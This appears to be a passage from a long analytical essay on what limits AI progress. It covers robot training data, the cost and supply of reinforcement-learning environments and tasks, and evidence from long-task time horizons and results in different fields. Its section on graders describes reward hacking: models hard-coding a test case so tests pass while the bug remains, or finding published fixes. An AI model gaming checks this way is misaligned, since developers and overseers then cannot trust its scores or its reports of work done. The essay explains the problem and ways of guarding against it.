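The same kind of test can help explain why other robots fail. If a person can do a job by controlling the robot remotely, with only its cameras to see by, then its hands and sensors are good enough for that job. Patel says that people can learn to operate almost any humanoid or robot arm within hours, and concludes that the main problem is how inefficiently AI learns. Goldberg describes remote operation as slow work that demands great skill and patience, but both agree that people can fold towels through a robot. When the same robot can't fold a towel by itself, the cause is its software or what the software has learned from.

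The result of the test is different for jobs that operators can't do remotely, or can do only very slowly. A person tying a knot relies on touch, and more recordings won't help a gripper that can't feel the string slip. In *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), Goldberg says the shortage of data is worst for this kind of dexterous work. Poor hardware may contribute to the shortage, because operators can't record good demonstrations of a job that the robot's hands can barely do.

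Data may not be enough even for a simple job. Ambi's machines handle about 500 parcels an hour, by the totals above, and drop a few. Ambi has more than 20 years of parcel recordings, so it is hard to blame these drops on a lack of experience. Damaged boxes or an unsuitable gripper are at least as likely causes.

Separating the effects of data and algorithms requires holding one fixed. Xiaomi's error fell when it added recordings, which is evidence that data was a limit. Dreamer 4 and the Gemma-based program learned from recordings by the same players, but Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe nearly three times as often, so the method made a large difference. In Freeway, the original EfficientZero scored 21.8 after two hours of play, while its successor scored zero after the same amount. More data might have raised the newer program's score, but the older program's result shows that more data wasn't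 necessary.

Goldberg proposes having robots learn less from data. Engineers already have reliable methods for calculating how an arm should move to reach a point and for filtering noise from a sensor, so a robot that uses them has to learn only the rest. He says Ambi's machines work this way and has been told that Waymo's cars do too. He expects systems that learn everything from data to overtake this approach eventually, but he thinks useful robots can be put to work sooner with it and can then collect the data those systems need.

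## What it costs to build training environments

Programming and office work avoid most of the physical problems of robotics, because a computer can run thousands of copies of a program at once. But someone still has to build the environment where a model practises, write the tasks and make a grader for each one. Developers buy much of this work from outside companies, so prices and spending partly indicate how scarce it is.

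### A coding task from start to finish

Suppose a software library wrongly treats 2100 as a leap year. To turn this fault into a training task, a builder creates an environment containing the library's files from before the fix, an operating system, and tools for reading, editing and running code. The builder then describes the fault in a prompt and asks the model to repair it. The model might take dozens of steps to find the right function, change it and try the result. The grader then runs the library's tests. Some of these failed before the repair, such as a test that February 2100 has 28 days, and the rest passed. The model scores a point only if they all pass now.

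Programmers have left the raw material for many such tasks on GitHub, a site where they share code and propose changes to each other's projects. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe how a project called SWE-rebench converts these changes into tasks automatically. (This is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.)

1. The researchers collected 450,000 proposed changes from 30,000 projects. They kept those that the project had accepted, that came with a good description of the problem, and that added or altered tests.
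2. A language model read each project's files and wrote instructions for installing it.
3. A program ran the tests with and without the original programmer's repair. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before the repair, every failing test passed afterwards, and no other test broke.

Only 21,336 tasks remained, fewer than 5% of the changes. That is still a useful number, since DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub.

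Environments for office software usually take more work to build. A developer can't easily give a model access to a company's real accounts, so builders make a working imitation of the program and fill it with invented data. In the Excel imitation described earlier, the grader has to accept a correct table that lists the regions in a different order and reject one that leaves a region out. Barber and Denain also mention copies of Airbnb, where the model looks for the cheapest two-bedroom flat on certain dates, and of the Bloomberg terminal, where it calculates companies' growth rates. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains just one task.

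### Why builders have to tune the difficulty

The common training methods compare a group of attempts at the same task. In a simple version, each attempt scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and the training algorithm subtracts the group's average from every score. If 16 of 64 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so the algorithm pushes the model towards each passing attempt with a strength of 0.75 and away from each failing one with a strength of 0.25. If all 64 fail or all 64 pass, every score equals the average, and the developer has paid for 64 attempts that don't change the model.

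If the model passes a task with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N:

| Model's pass rate | Chance that 64 attempts all fail | Chance that 128 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 88% |
| 1% | 53% | 28% |
| 2% | 27% | 8% |
| 5% | 4% | 0.1% |

Consistent with this, several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If every attempt fails, the task may also be impossible because the builder made a mistake. One founder of an environment company said a task with no passes is acceptable only if another person has solved it without seeing the answer.

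A task's difficulty depends on the model, so its usefulness changes during training. One interviewee suggested starting with a mixture of tasks that the model passes 0%, 5% and 30% of the time. As the model improves, it starts to pass some of the tasks it used to always fail, and the developer might discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

When every attempt fails, developers can instead train the model to imitate a single good solution. This method doesn't require comparing attempts or having a reliable grader, but an expert or a stronger model has to produce the solution. One founder said that laboratories behind the leaders tend to prefer this method because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

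### Graders that models can fool

A model reward hacks when it scores well without doing the task. In the leap-year example, it could pass the tests by adding a line that returns 28 days for February 2100, while leaving the same fault in place for 2200. Interviewees described real cases in which models searched for a published solution or found the programmer's fix in a later version of the project. To prevent this, builders have to remove the later versions, limit web access and write tests that a shortcut won't pass.

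The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently said that resistance to reward hacking was the quality they most wanted in a training environment. One founder said that achieving it takes "many many iterations" of checking. Reward hacking remained a top concern in January 2026, even though models had become less likely to do it over the previous year.

Even an honest solution can pass the tests and still be poor work. Some fixes for the same bug will be much easier to maintain than others, and ordinary tests don't measure that. A set of slides or a legal memo has no tests to run, so the grader is often a second model that marks the work against a list of criteria, which experts usually write. Firms such as Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data, supply many of these lists.

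Interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. A contractor paid to write an original task may secretly have a language model write it. A researcher at one laboratory complained that suppliers use AI to produce buggy imitation websites, which makes many of the environments on sale useless. One founder said that only the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality kept the company from earning more.

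Founders who say that good environments are scarce are also advertising their own products, but their claim is more credible because researchers who buy or build environments described the same problem. A sample of eighteen people is enough to identify the difficulties but too small to measure how much those difficulties slow progress.

### What environments and tasks cost

The prices that Barber and Denain collected in January 2026 vary widely:

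| Purchase | Usual price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, and rarely $20,000 |
| Imitation of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Good imitation of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price |

An imitation website or app costs less per task when it supports many tasks. A $20,000 website used for 200 tasks adds $100 to the cost of each, while a $300,000 copy of Slack adds $1,500. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of imitation websites, which it can reuse for later models. At $20,000 each, 300 of them would cost about $6 million. Simple websites are a small expense for a large laboratory, and most of the cost comes from the tasks and the more realistic software.

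A seller who asks four or five times as much for an exclusive deal probably expects to find about four or five customers otherwise, which suggests that there are few buyers. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) reports that Halluminate, which builds environments for financial work, has four leading American laboratories among its customers. Exclusive deals also mean that several companies may pay to build nearly the same environment.

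Prices for the best tasks have since risen. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis analysts said that the best software engineering tasks were selling for five-figure sums, as 许 reports in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*. Such prices had been rare in January. The increase could mean that demand is growing faster than supply, but a task that requires a model to build a whole product also takes more work to make than one that requires it to fix a single bug. Without a price for tasks of constant difficulty, one can't tell how much of the increase is due to scarcity.

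### Mechanize's estimate of compute per task

Laboratories may be willing to pay a lot for a task because they spend so much compute on it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, worked out how much. They assumed that a model makes 64 attempts at each task in a training run, that each attempt would soon be about 500,000 tokens long, and that a million tokens cost $15, the price xAI charged for its Grok 4 model:

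64 attempts × 500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens = $480

If the developer uses the task in five research and training runs, the compute costs $2,400 in total. At the 100,000 tokens per attempt that they considered typical in August 2025, it costs $96 per run, or $480 for all five. They argued that a laboratory spending $2,400 on compute for a task shouldn't settle for a task that cost $100. They predicted that within about a year laboratories would be paying a few thousand dollars per task.

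The three authors run Mechanize, a company that sells environments, so they benefit if laboratories accept this argument. The $15 is the price customers pay, not xAI's cost of running the model. SemiAnalysis estimates that leading laboratories' gross margin on such sales is above 85%. If xAI's margin was similar, the actual cost would be no more than about $72 per run, or $360 for five runs. The higher figure, based on the $15 price, is right only if the laboratory could otherwise have sold the same computing time to customers. The calculation also leaves out the compute needed to update the weights after the attempts.

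Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a similar estimate in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He guessed that a model would make 100 to 1,000 attempts at a hard software task, at $0.10 to $1 each, for a total of $10 to $1,000. He also thought it could be reasonable to spend roughly as much on making an environment as on training with it. One reader thought his figure was 10 to 100 times too low, because a training run might have 100 steps with about 100 attempts in each, or about 10,000 attempts in total. But those attempts would normally be spread over many tasks, so the objection holds only if the model keeps attempting the same task.

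Mechanize's prediction has been fairly accurate. Tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 in January 2026, somewhat less than predicted, and by July the best software tasks cost more than predicted. But the calculation doesn't show that a model learns more from one expensive task than from several cheap ones. If a program can generate a good task for $5, it makes sense to spend $2,400 of compute on that task too.

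### Spending on environments and on compute

In September 2025, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's projected research compute for 2026, about $19 billion. This sets one company's plan against a larger company's projection, but the ratio is similar when both figures are Anthropic's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, about 18 times half the reported annual environment budget. The computing figure probably includes the cost of serving customers.

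An input can be important even if it accounts for a small share of spending. A bakery spends much less on yeast than on flour, but it can't replace the yeast with more flour. The share would be more informative if laboratories could buy as many good tasks as they wanted at the going price, because they would then keep buying until another dollar spent on tasks helped no more than another dollar spent on compute. But Barber and Denain's interviewees say that extra money doesn't readily produce more good tasks, so spending can stay low because few good tasks are available to buy.

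The compute figure also covers much more than training the models that a company releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about 10% of it on final training runs. The share was 12% at Zhipu and 23% at MiniMax, another Chinese developer. The rest went to experiments, unreleased models and synthetic data, so part of the compute figure is spending on data. If OpenAI's share were still 10% in 2026, its final runs would cost about $1.9 billion, and a $1 billion budget for environments would be about half that.

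Greenblatt calculated how many environments $1 billion would buy at different prices. At $2,400 of compute for each, Mechanize's figure, using them would cost:

| Price of an environment | Number for $1 billion | Compute to train on them |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 million | $24 billion |
| $1,000 | 1 million | $2.4 billion |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | $240 million |

If environments were very cheap, the laboratory would run out of compute long before it had used them all. If they were expensive, it could train on every one several times, although attempts at expensive tasks are usually longer and so use more compute. With the same $1 billion, either compute or the supply of environments can therefore limit training.

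### The market in late 2026

Spending on human-made data has grown fast. *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元* (張, 2026) cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that each leading laboratory spends about $1 billion a year on such data. 许 reports another estimate from the same firm, which puts the major laboratories' data budgets for 2026 at more than $10 billion in total. The larger figure may include environments and other purchases that the smaller one leaves out.

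Sellers' revenue figures are firmer. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that develop large models, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. By June, its annualized revenue was $2 billion. Snorkel AI, which sells finished datasets and environments, grew from about $20 million in revenue a year to more than $350 million in roughly twelve months. Halluminate has nine employees and mid-eight-figure annual revenue, or several million dollars per employee.

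Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue, roughly $410 million for the half-year, to the professionals who do the work. At the salary of $100,000 a year that Kokotajlo assumed in the debate over Bio Anchors, this would employ about 8,000 people full-time, four times as many as he had imagined.

The revenue growth shows that laboratories consider the data worth buying and that suppliers can expand quickly, which is evidence against a rigid shortage. But revenue depends on both price and quantity and doesn't measure quality, so it can't show whether the supply of good tasks has grown as fast as the laboratories' need for them.

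### Can more money solve the shortage?

Investors have put large sums into these suppliers. Mercor raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). Snorkel raised $350 million at a $3.5 billion valuation, according to *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Mercor also bought Deeptune, which builds environments, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026).

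Laboratories have also tried to get more environments for their money. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic buys from more than a dozen environment companies, advises some of them, and wants enough competition to push prices down. Buying from so many suppliers also means having to manage them all. They think OpenAI buys from fewer companies but spends more in total, and is building its own team to avoid paying suppliers' profit margins.

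Managers for this work are harder to hire than workers. A laboratory can hire a thousand more accountants in a month, but it also needs people who know what accountants do, can tell which tasks are difficult for the current model, and will notice when a grader rewards the wrong thing. A laboratory can pay to train such people, but training takes time. The interviews therefore support the claim that a shortage of managers slows the building of environments better than the claim that it sets a fixed limit.

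### Can existing software supply the tasks?

The low yield from GitHub comes partly from strict filtering. A builder can get many more tasks from the same projects by adding faults to code that already works. Kourabi and Patel describe a method called SWE-smith, which does this in several ways:

- A language model introduces a subtle error into a working function.
- A program makes a mechanical change, such as removing a loop or reversing the two branches of a condition.
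- A language model undoes an improvement that a programmer made earlier.
- The method combines several small faults into a harder task that spans more than one file.

One method makes tasks by adding faults to working code, keeping a fault only if it makes at least one existing test fail. This works because breaking a program is usually easier than repairing it, and the original code is a known solution. A model can therefore make tasks that it can't yet solve reliably. But these faults may not resemble the mistakes programmers make, and the method needs a project with good tests.

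Private code is another source. Kourabi and Patel believe some buyers have acquired failed start-ups just for their code because demand is so high. Companies that own a product can also see how people use it. The coding company Cursor can build tasks from its users' work, and Google owns the spreadsheet, document and email apps that other developers have to imitate, though internal politics may slow its use of them. Some owners also restrict access to their products. Google has made it harder to collect material from Gmail, and Amazon blocks most AI agents from its shop.

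Existing software can provide the setting for a training environment more easily than it can provide the tasks. A hospital's records system already works, but someone still has to decide what a doctor would use it for and how to recognise a good answer. Training environments for programming are unusually easy to build because programmers routinely write down the request, the solution and the tests.

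### Can models build environments themselves?

Language models already do part of the work, including the installation instructions and artificial bugs in the coding examples. At Snorkel, experts design the scenarios and marking criteria, and thousands of specialised models do much of the quality control, according to 中财网's *AI训练数据需求井喷 Snorkel AI估值3倍飙升至35亿美元* (2026). If this works well, it would relieve the bottleneck that Barber and Denain's interviewees complained about most. Mercor says it spends three times as much on running AI models as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. It also expects its gross margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030, which would leave a smaller share of revenue for the experts.

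Snorkel's chief executive, Alex Ratner, told Reuters that for the foreseeable future people will have a part in all the data that laboratories use, and that all of it will also need automation to keep up with its growing complexity. His company sells a mixture of human work and automation, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but it matches how the coding pipelines work, which automate the labour around a human programmer's original work.

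Mechanize is more doubtful about automation. Erdil and colleagues predicted that laboratories would turn away from automatically generated tasks and pay full-time specialists to spend months designing better ones. Mechanize's *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* argues that models trained in a few narrow settings perform poorly outside them, and that the field will move to training across thousands of varied environments. Designing that many environments carefully by hand would take a lot of labour and be expensive, which gives laboratories a strong reason to automate as much as they can.

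A generator that could also invent varied, useful tasks and grade them reliably would largely end the shortage. Clune had hoped for something similar with generated game worlds. Computer tasks are easier to generate than physical worlds, but grading is still the hard part. If the same model writes the task, the solution and the grading criteria, it can make the same mistake in all three. Executable tests catch many such errors in code, but it may take a doctor to notice that a plausible medical answer is wrong.

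### Greenblatt's doubts about a sudden jump

Greenblatt thought that much better environments were unlikely to produce a sudden leap in ability. Some people expected such a leap because they believed laboratories had increased the compute for reinforcement learning but had trained on poor tasks. Laboratories had already been improving their environments in late 2024 and 2025, and Greenblatt expected that this had driven a substantial part of the progress in that period. He thought further improvements would be needed just to keep progress on the same trend.

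He acknowledged that laboratories might only recently have begun to take training environments seriously. But they would have to move people and money from other projects that were probably nearly as useful. Progress would jump only if environments were a much better investment than the projects they replaced, and he saw little public evidence of that.

He gave a similar answer to the idea that models will soon build their own environments and set off rapid improvement. Before a model can build good environments alone, it can help people build mediocre ones, so the benefit should arrive gradually. He guessed that engineers need a few days to make a good new class of environments. To do the job mostly by itself, a model would therefore have to complete day-long tasks with at least 80% reliability. He expected models to reach that level in about three years, but they have become much better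 at long software tasks since he wrote this in 2025, so it may happen sooner.

Greenblatt expected better environments to drive a substantial part of progress for a year or two, and thought that most of the improvement might come from learning how to make them rather than from spending more. He was arguing only about whether the effect would appear as a jump. Progress could follow a steady trend even if environments were a serious constraint, as long as developers kept working to relieve it, so the trend can't show how much faster progress would be if good tasks were free.

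### Evidence that compute still limits progress

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning makes poor use of extra compute. From OpenAI's charts for its early reasoning models, he estimated that it takes about 10,000 times as much training compute to match the gain from using 100 times as much compute when answering. On a mathematics competition, 100 times as much training compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times as much compute for answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. Laboratories could increase training compute greatly at first because they had started with so little, but he thinks further increases of that size will soon be impractical.

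Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that these estimates rest on a few points in charts with no numbers on the compute axis. In one study at smaller scales, a better training algorithm more than doubled the gain from each increase in compute. Epoch AI adds that better and more varied tasks have probably improved the returns to compute since OpenAI's early models. If so, how much compute a developer needs depends partly on its environments, and some of what looks like a chip shortage may come from a lack of good tasks.

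Companies nevertheless behave as if they need far more chips. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, according to Forlini (2026). Much of that may go to serving customers rather than training. Still, a company would have less reason to plan such spending if it expected its chips to sit idle for lack of tasks.

Chinese developers can buy training data and some environments from American companies, but they also need the compute to use them. China's six largest laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), though nobody has published how much of that goes to environments. Kourabi and Patel think Moonshot is a customer of Surge, a large American supplier, and that access to environments greatly improved its Kimi K2 Thinking model. They also think successful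 Chinese suppliers would greatly speed up the growth of reinforcement learning at Chinese laboratories, but only if the laboratories had enough compute.

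## Long tasks and uneven progress since 2025

If a lack of experience holds AI back in computer work, it is most likely to do so in long projects. A model gets a score for fixing a bug within minutes or hours, whereas one that ran a research project for six months would get very few scores, however much the developer had paid for the training environment.

### Why long tasks teach slowly

Suppose each attempt at a task ends in a single score, pass or fail. The number of scores a model gets from a million tokens then depends only on how long an attempt is:

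| Task | Tokens per attempt | Scores per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two three-digit numbers, with working | 200 | 5,000 |
| Long software task | 500,000 | 2 |
| Six-month project | 10 million | 0.1 |

Mechanize expected software attempts to reach the middle length, and the other two lengths are illustrative. With these figures, a model gets 50,000 times as many scores per token from the sum as from the project.

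A pass-or-fail score also carries at most one bit of information, whether it covers the 200 tokens of the sum or the 10 million of the project. A simple training method pushes all the tokens in an attempt the same way. If the project succeeds, the method reinforces a mistake from the third week along with the decision that made up for it in the tenth. It can separate the effects of the two only by comparing many attempts.

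A developer could afford the computing for those 64 attempts, which would use 640 million tokens and cost $9,600 at the price Mechanize used. Time is a bigger obstacle, because an attempt takes six months at any computing speed if the project depends on customers, suppliers or laboratory experiments. The 64 copies can work at the same time, but the algorithm can't adjust the model until they finish, so a hundred rounds of adjustment would take fifty years.

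Developers can avoid the wait by having a model imitate people who have already done the work, but few people record a project from start to finish. It may also take years to find out whether a recorded project was worth imitating.

Another option is to score milestones. Scoring a thousand of them in the six-month project would raise the rate to 100 scores per million tokens. But someone has to choose milestones that lead to success, or the model will learn to reach them without advancing the project. AlphaZero's network could estimate who would win from any position, which is an ideal way to score milestones, but it learned to do so from millions of finished games.

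### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI has to move beyond human data. In their view, a system that imitates people can't go far beyond what people know, and developers would soon use up most of the good human data in mathematics, programming and science.

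They proposed that an AI agent should learn mainly from its own actions, in a stream of experience that continues for years instead of starting afresh with each conversation. Its rewards should come from measured results, because a person who judges plans before anyone tries them can't reward ideas whose value they don't recognise. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results. Their main example of success was AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 proofs written by people. It generated a hundred million more by practising with a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language.

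AlphaProof is a favourable case because a proof checker returns a result almost at once and a developer can run thousands of copies. The health assistant gets only one set of sleep data per user per night. Millions of users would supply plenty of data, but if a change of diet takes five years to prevent an illness, evidence of that effect also takes five years to collect. Silver and Sutton's proposal therefore deals with the supply of experience better than with the delay. Early measurements shorten the delay only when they predict the final result.

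### A forecast of years or decades

A 2025 post on LessWrong based a forecast on the problem of long tasks. It responded to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes a superhuman programmer by March 2027. The scenario's forecasters had extended a trend in the length of tasks AI can do until it reached programming projects that take people six months.

The post estimated that a model doing such a project would need about a million tokens in its context. The papers, code, experiment logs and feedback come to about 2.4 million tokens, and the model could cut roughly half by summarising. Some models of the time accepted a million tokens but used them badly. GPT-4.1, for example, was only 60% accurate on simple recall with 128,000 tokens.

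A model can also look up old material or compress what it has read. But the author argued that it needs examples of long work to learn what to look up and what to keep. A model trained only on three-token phrases couldn't write a coherent page, and one trained on documents of a few thousand tokens likewise couldn't write a coherent work of a million. Finished work would not be enough, because a research paper usually leaves out the earlier experiments that led to its idea. Models could not write the missing records themselves, because they had not yet learned to do long work. People would have to write them, and the author thought this might delay AI by anything from a few years to several decades.

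The upper end of that range looks too high even on the post's own assumptions. According to the post, *AI 2027* assumed that laboratories would pay 20,000 people to record themselves doing long tasks. If each person finished two six-month projects a year, they would produce 40,000 records, more than the 24,667 GitHub tasks DeepSeek used for V3.2. Paying each person $100,000 a year would cost $2 billion annually, about a fifth of what SemiAnalysis thinks the major laboratories are spending on data in 2026. The delay would therefore last decades only if models needed far more records than this or if most of the records were useless. The author left both possibilities open and pointed out that most new companies fail within ten years, so a model that learned from their files might learn to fail.

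### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the trend that *AI 2027* extended. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it should complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) put the best model's horizon at about 50 minutes in March 2025 and found that horizons had doubled every seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

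That is tenfold growth a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reported this pace early in 2026 and forecast that it would drop in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets, but it had not dropped by November. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalled a January guess that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model was already at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

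The intervals are wide because METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would take to do them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that a plausible error in the human times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting the 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

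A tenfold increase in task length isn't always the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, so the step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. All of the growth since March 2025 has been above 30 minutes, so the easier step can't explain its speed.

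These results count heavily against part of the LessWrong forecast. Its author expected that records of long projects would become necessary at some point before the horizon reached six months, and thought it premature to expect the trend to speed up. The horizon has since grown about thirtyfold, at a faster rate than before. Developers don't publish the lengths of their training tasks, so some may have made progress by buying long tasks at high prices. In that case, the shortage was real, but developers relieved it within months by spending money.

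Toby Ord suggested another explanation in 2025. If a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, its horizon depends only on that chance. A 50-minute horizon corresponds to a 56% chance per hour, and a 27-hour horizon to 2.5%. A model could improve this much by training only on short tasks until it made fewer mistakes. This would stop working if long projects need skills that short tasks never call for, such as noticing in the third month that the original plan was wrong.

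Nobody has yet tested models on enough work of that length to know. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, which is 37 times the current horizon. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, models would reach that length in mid-2028. *AI 2027* assumed that real projects are harder than METR's tests, and that a model would need a ten-year horizon on the tests to do six months of real work. On the same trend, that would take until autumn 2029. If horizons stall well before then while computing keeps growing, the post may still prove right.

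The shortage of long experience also affects testing. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people try each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work and cost more than $1 million. For 1,000-hour tasks, the same design would take 100,000 hours and cost more than $30 million. A developer training on such tasks might not need the human timings, but would still need the tasks and a way to grade them.

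### What the tests leave out

METR's tasks are self-contained and have a clear goal that a program can usually check. The human completion times come from people new to the project, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a model's time horizon to what a new employee or freelancer could do, rather than an experienced employee. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task. In a typical long task, such as debugging a complicated system, each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

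Models do much worse on work inside companies. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the tasks from its researchers that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a horizon of about two or three hours, a tenth of METR's 27 hours. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had described the company's system as able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both reports can be true if most of the tasks researchers hand over are badly defined.

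Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that the forecasts are far too optimistic. He estimates that the best models' horizon at 80% reliability is 26.7 hours on the tests, but only 12 minutes in OpenAI's internal data and 9 minutes in Google's, which gives ratios of 133 and 177. However, Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from an index of other benchmarks; METR didn't measure it. When he compared the same models inside and outside the companies, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. The 80% threshold is also very sensitive to impossible requests. If more than a fifth of the tasks employees assign are impossible, even a perfect system will fall short of 80% at every task length.

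The gap is too large to dismiss, and missing experience could explain some of it. An employee knows what colleagues tried last year and why it failed, and training sets contain little of this knowledge. But a new employee also lacks it and can get it by asking, so some of the gap may exist because the model wasn't told enough about the task.

METR has started to test judgment directly. In one task, models had to design new AI tests, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work because success is vague or slow to confirm, so a shortage of experience should limit models most here. Models still seem to be improving. METR rated the test designs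 of a year ago "clearly below the bar" and those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", though the newer rating seems at odds with the finding that none of the designs were useful.

### Mathematics and freelance work

The leading models use much the same methods and hardware for every kind of computer work, so comparing fields is one way to look for the effect of experience. The measures differ too much to rank the fields exactly:

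| Kind of work | Who or what checks it | Result in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open problems in mathematics | Mathematicians, and proof checkers for some results | 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems solved in six months |
| METR's long software tasks | Mostly automatic tests | Half of tasks that take up to 27 hours |
| Freelance projects | People who compare the result with a professional's | 41.3% at least as good |
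| Two-to-four-hour research tasks at OpenAI | The company's own assessment | 46% finished |

Mathematics is the best evidence that a shortage of human data doesn't have to matter. Microsoft AI had only 0.3 trillion tokens of mathematical text, the least of any kind it collected, yet the most impressive results have come in mathematics. The blogger djbinder found in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) that at most four of the 100 problems had been solved in any earlier year. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, both proofs came with versions for the proof checker Lean.

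Such problems are also long tasks, since mathematicians had worked on some of them for decades. But a model can break a proof into smaller claims and check each one straight away, which it can't do with a six-month business project. This suggests that length is less of an obstacle than having to wait until the end to find out whether the work succeeded. Most of the successes did not come from finding a single counterexample, which would be especially easy to check. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

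Freelance work has no equivalent of a proof checker, so the Remote Labor Index relies on human judges. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. It gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design, and people judge whether a client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. At first, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

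A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage of suitable experience. Either skills carried over from programming and other fields with ample training material, or developers found enough practice material for this kind of work. The second explanation is plausible because Barber and Denain's interviewees expected rapid growth in environments for office tasks and had noticed more demand for longer tasks. The remaining 59% could reflect a lack of experience, weak software for handling drawings and video, or briefs that only the original client fully understood.

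Other comparisons support a role for practice. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers had made a special effort and a program can check the answers. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, though Epoch AI had too little earlier data to be sure. Models take that test without external tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning has mostly neglected.

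METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined fields such as self-driving and general computer use. Time horizons differed greatly between fields but grew exponentially at similar rates. If experience were the binding constraint in fields with shorter horizons, their growth would probably flatten while programming continued to improve. The similar growth rates suggest instead that these fields started later, though METR's data for many of them were less reliable than its data for software.

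None of these comparisons isolates experience, because the fields with plenty of it have other advantages. Software and mathematics are easy to check, and the people who build AI understand them well. Software also makes a lot of money. Progress in handling physical objects is slower, but robots also have poor hands and sensors. Having many practice tasks doesn't guarantee success either. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents did 79% of checks on training runs correctly but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models. Programming has the most training environments of any field, so the difference probably comes from how hard the tasks are.

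### Moonshot's missing cyberattack data

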